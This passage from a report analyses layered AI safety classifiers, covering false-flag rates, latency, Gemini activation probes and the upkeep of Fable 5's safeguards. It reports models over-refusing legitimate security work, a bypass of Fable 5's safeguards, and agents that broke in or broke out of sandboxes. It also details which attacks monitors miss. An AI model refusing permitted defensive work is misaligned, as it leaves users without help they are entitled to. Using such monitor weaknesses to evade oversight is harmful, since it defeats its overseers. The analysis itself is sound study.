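| 0 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 5,600 | 6,300 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 9,900 | 11,000 |
| 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 5,600 | 11,000 |
| 0.43 | 0 | 0.51 | 9,900 | 19,300 |

If a design change equally lowers the correlation between two layers' misses and the correlation between their false flags, the second layer's extra catches and extra false refusals grow in the same proportion, so each extra catch still brings as many false refusals as before. Under an "any" rule, the ideal second layer misses different harmful requests from the first but flags the same harmless ones. Such a layer is hard to find because a new mechanism or training set tends to change both kinds of error. Yang's rules and judges, for example, usually missed different dangerous actions, but they also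 wrongly flagged different harmless ones.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a stack catches every harmful request but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags the harmful one and about 1,000 others, so about one flag in 1,000 is correct. Since the stack already catches every harmful request, the developer can improve this ratio only by reducing false flags or by looking where harm is more common, such as in accounts with a suspicious history.

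A service that gets a million requests a day and flags about 10,000 of them would need about 48 reviewers, each working seven hours a day and spending two minutes on each flag. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every five days, and few people stay alert under those conditions. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05 percent of all live traffic. If the service's false-positive rate were 0.05 percent, about 2 percent of its flags would be correct.

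A second detector can shorten the queue if reviewers see only requests that both detectors flag. If the second detector catches 90 percent of harmful requests and its false flags are independent of the first detector's, reviewers get 9 real cases and about 100 false flags a day. If the false flags have a correlation of 0.43, the number reaching reviewers rises to about 4,400 a day, with the same 9 real cases.

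Automatic bans are riskier still. If one of 100,000 accounts belongs to an attacker and each account sends 100 requests a month, a ban at the first flag would remove 63 percent of the innocent accounts. A ban after five flags would remove about 340 of them if false flags fell at random. But if 1,000 of the accounts belong to people like the nurse, whose questions trigger a false flag 20 percent of the time, nearly all of those 1,000 would be banned too, and most of the banned users would be professionals doing their jobs.

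A false flag does less harm when the response to it is milder. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the public version of the strongest model Anthropic had in June 2026, a less capable model answers instead. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions at launch. If each session had 20 messages and flags were independent, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of messages, so per-session and per-message rates aren't directly comparable.

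The weaker model recovers much, but not all, of the lost usefulness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and still got the highest score recorded at the time. Its ranking dropped significantly on tests that counted refusals as failures.

### Delay in series, in parallel and in a cascade

The time a check takes varies widely. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, timed 22 guard configurations. The fastest small classifier took about 0.04 seconds per prompt, Llama Guard took 1 to 1.5 seconds, and a language model that reasoned step by step took up to 8.9 seconds.

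Suppose a stack has a small classifier that takes 0.05 seconds and a guard model that takes 1 second. The protected model needs 0.6 seconds to produce its first word. In the cascade, the classifier passes 8 percent of requests to the guard.

| Arrangement | Wait for the first word | Guard runs per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0.6 s | 0 |
| In series, before the model starts | 1.65 s | 100 |
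| In parallel, before the model starts | 1.6 s | 100 |
| In parallel with the model, answer held until both finish | 1.0 s | 100 |
| Cascade, before the model starts | 0.65 s, or 1.65 s if escalated | 8 |
| Cascade alongside the model, answer held until it finishes | 0.6 s, or 1.05 s if escalated | 8 |

Running the two checks at the same time saves almost nothing here, because the guard takes most of their combined time, but running them while the model works saves much more. This adds little computing, since the model's work is wasted only on requests the stack blocks. With many layers in parallel, each request waits for the slowest. If each of seven layers is slow on 1 percent of requests, independently of the others, 6.8 percent of requests are slowed by at least one layer.

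The delay from screening the answer is harder to hide from the user. Suppose the model takes 10 seconds to write 500 tokens. A screen that reads the finished answer in 1 second makes the user wait 11.6 seconds for the first word. If the screen checks batches of 50 tokens in 0.2 seconds each and releases every batch once it passes, the first words appear after 1.8 seconds and the rest follow at normal speed. Showing tokens immediately removes the screening delay, but the user may have seen up to 60 tokens of a harmful passage by the time the screen stops it.

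Checking in batches can also multiply the computation. A classifier that rereads the answer from the start at every check processes 2,750 tokens instead of 500, unless it stores its earlier work. An activation probe avoids both problems because it can score each token almost as soon as the model computes it.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The best public figures on cost come from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which tested ways to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Its probes were over 10,000 times cheaper than a language-model classifier. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model prompted to classify the same requests.

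| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages, missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks that Gemini disguised as part of a story, missed | 42% | 21% |

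The probe's weighted average error across all the test sets was 2.64 percent, and Flash's was 2.04 percent. The researchers then combined them in a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone. The improvement is plausible because the two detectors are weak on different kinds of request, but the error bars are wide and overlap. The comparison also uses the best point on a curve computed from the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

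In a cascade where a probe escalates some inputs to Flash, Flash accounts for nearly all the cost, so escalating less often would save much more than using a cheaper probe. The tested probes read only prompts, so the results don't show how well they would screen a streamed answer.

When choosing thresholds, the researchers gave one percentage point of false flags on ordinary prompts the same weight as ten points of misses. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, then over 100,000 requests a point of false flags means about 1,000 false refusals, and ten points of misses means an average of 0.1 missed harmful requests. The weighting therefore treats one miss as equal to 10,000 false refusals. By that standard, a second layer that causes 11,000 false refusals for each extra harmful request it catches is narrowly not worth adding, while one that causes 6,300 is worth adding. The true base rate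 may be very different, but a developer can repeat the calculation with its own figures.

### Security and usefulness in single guards

Kumar and colleagues propose that no guardrail can minimise missed harm, lost usefulness and inconvenience at once. Their clearest evidence comes from testing four general models as guards under three sets of instructions. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four models. Higher is better in every column except the last.

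| Instructions | Alarming but harmless prompts | Public jailbreak set | Jailbreaks in long prompts | Seconds per attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| Detailed | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 6.0 |

Detailed instructions improved security considerably and reduced usefulness slightly. Adding step-by-step reasoning tripled the delay and helped mainly on long prompts. If every prompt in the first column's test set counts as harmless, the models wrongly flagged about 11 percent of them with short instructions and 23 percent with reasoning.

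These results support a trade-off among good guards, but they can't show that it always holds. A developer can still improve on every measure by replacing a poor guard. Guardrails AI's product, for example, was slower than Enkrypt AI's and scored lower on all ten test sets. However, Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, and they compiled the test set of long prompts on which its product got a perfect score. The models are also old by now. The study tested guards one at a time, so it doesn't show how the trade-off changes in a stack.

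### Security professionals whose work safeguards block

The Gemini study gives a wrong flag on a harmless security question one twenty-fifth the weight of a wrong flag on an ordinary prompt. That makes sense for the average user, but it shifts false refusals onto people who defend computer systems.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured over-blocking with 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8 percent for requests to secure a system's settings and 34.3 percent for malware analysis. The study covers only the models' own refusals, so external classifiers would add to these figures.

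Prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation had a refusal rate of 21.8 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from refused prompts, the rate for that group fell to 13.7 percent. Some drop is expected from retesting only refused prompts, since a second attempt may succeed by luck. Giving little weight to a claim anyone can type is reasonable, but treating the claim as suspicious penalises honest users. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by what they would contribute to an attack or a defence. The framework weighs the offensive contribution and risk against the defensive benefit, how often legitimate users need such help, and the technical complexity.

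Most evidence on newer systems is testimony from people with a stake in it. An IBM security researcher complained that Fable 5 wouldn't even read a blog post, according to poweredbyai.app's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Industry representatives told the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that even verified professionals get a full answer one day and a refusal the next (*Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*, 2026). In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer says a safeguard stopped Claude Code during a one-line security fix to his own product. He objects that an exemption requires identity documents and a wait of several business days.

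*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security vendor Cisco, describes a more serious case. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its usual hosted model refused to help, and switching to an open-weight model delayed the company's response. Bianco advises security teams to track refusal rates and keep a fallback model ready, which is sensible even if such refusals are rare.

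Like the critics of OpenAI's Blue tier, Bianco argues that safeguards slow defenders more than attackers who use open models. The strength of this argument depends on how much better the protected models are than open ones. Bianco thinks open models have closed most of the gap. But Anthropic relays an unnamed security firm's claim that other leading models had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs found by Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's restricted model. If that is typical, withholding such a model still keeps something valuable from both attackers and unverified defenders.

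### What upkeep involves

Fable 5's first months show how much work a classifier can need after release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. Three days after release, the US government imposed export controls, partly because Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. A retrained classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

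Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because building a narrower one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier to reduce false refusals and checking that it still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's own tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often after the update.

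Later versions blocked less in cybersecurity too. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 had 60 percent fewer false positives, partly because its policy now allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust, but a lower block count doesn't show whether they missed more harmful requests.

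Thresholds and probes may also fail when traffic changes. In the Gemini study, a standard attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88 percent of attack requests placed inside very long ones. Another design flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts. The selected probe had error rates of 3.0 and 1.2 percent on these tests, but finding it took a search through many designs. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. A developer could face this problem without changing anything if its users start pasting in whole code repositories.

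The amount of retesting grows faster than the number of layers. Seven layers form 21 pairs, and replacing one layer means remeasuring the overlap for six of them. A new protected model affects all 21, because it answers different requests and its probes need retraining. If the model and each layer change four times a year, the developer has 32 changes a year to test, not counting model versions that a provider substitutes without being asked.

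More layers also mean more software that can fail or leak. If each of seven layers works 99.9 percent of the time and their outages are independent, at least one will be down for a total of about five hours in a 30-day month. Each layer that reads messages is another place where an intruder might find them, and reviewing messages over time requires storing them. Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that would let business customers keep this data on cloud storage they control, which protects their privacy but gives them another component to secure.
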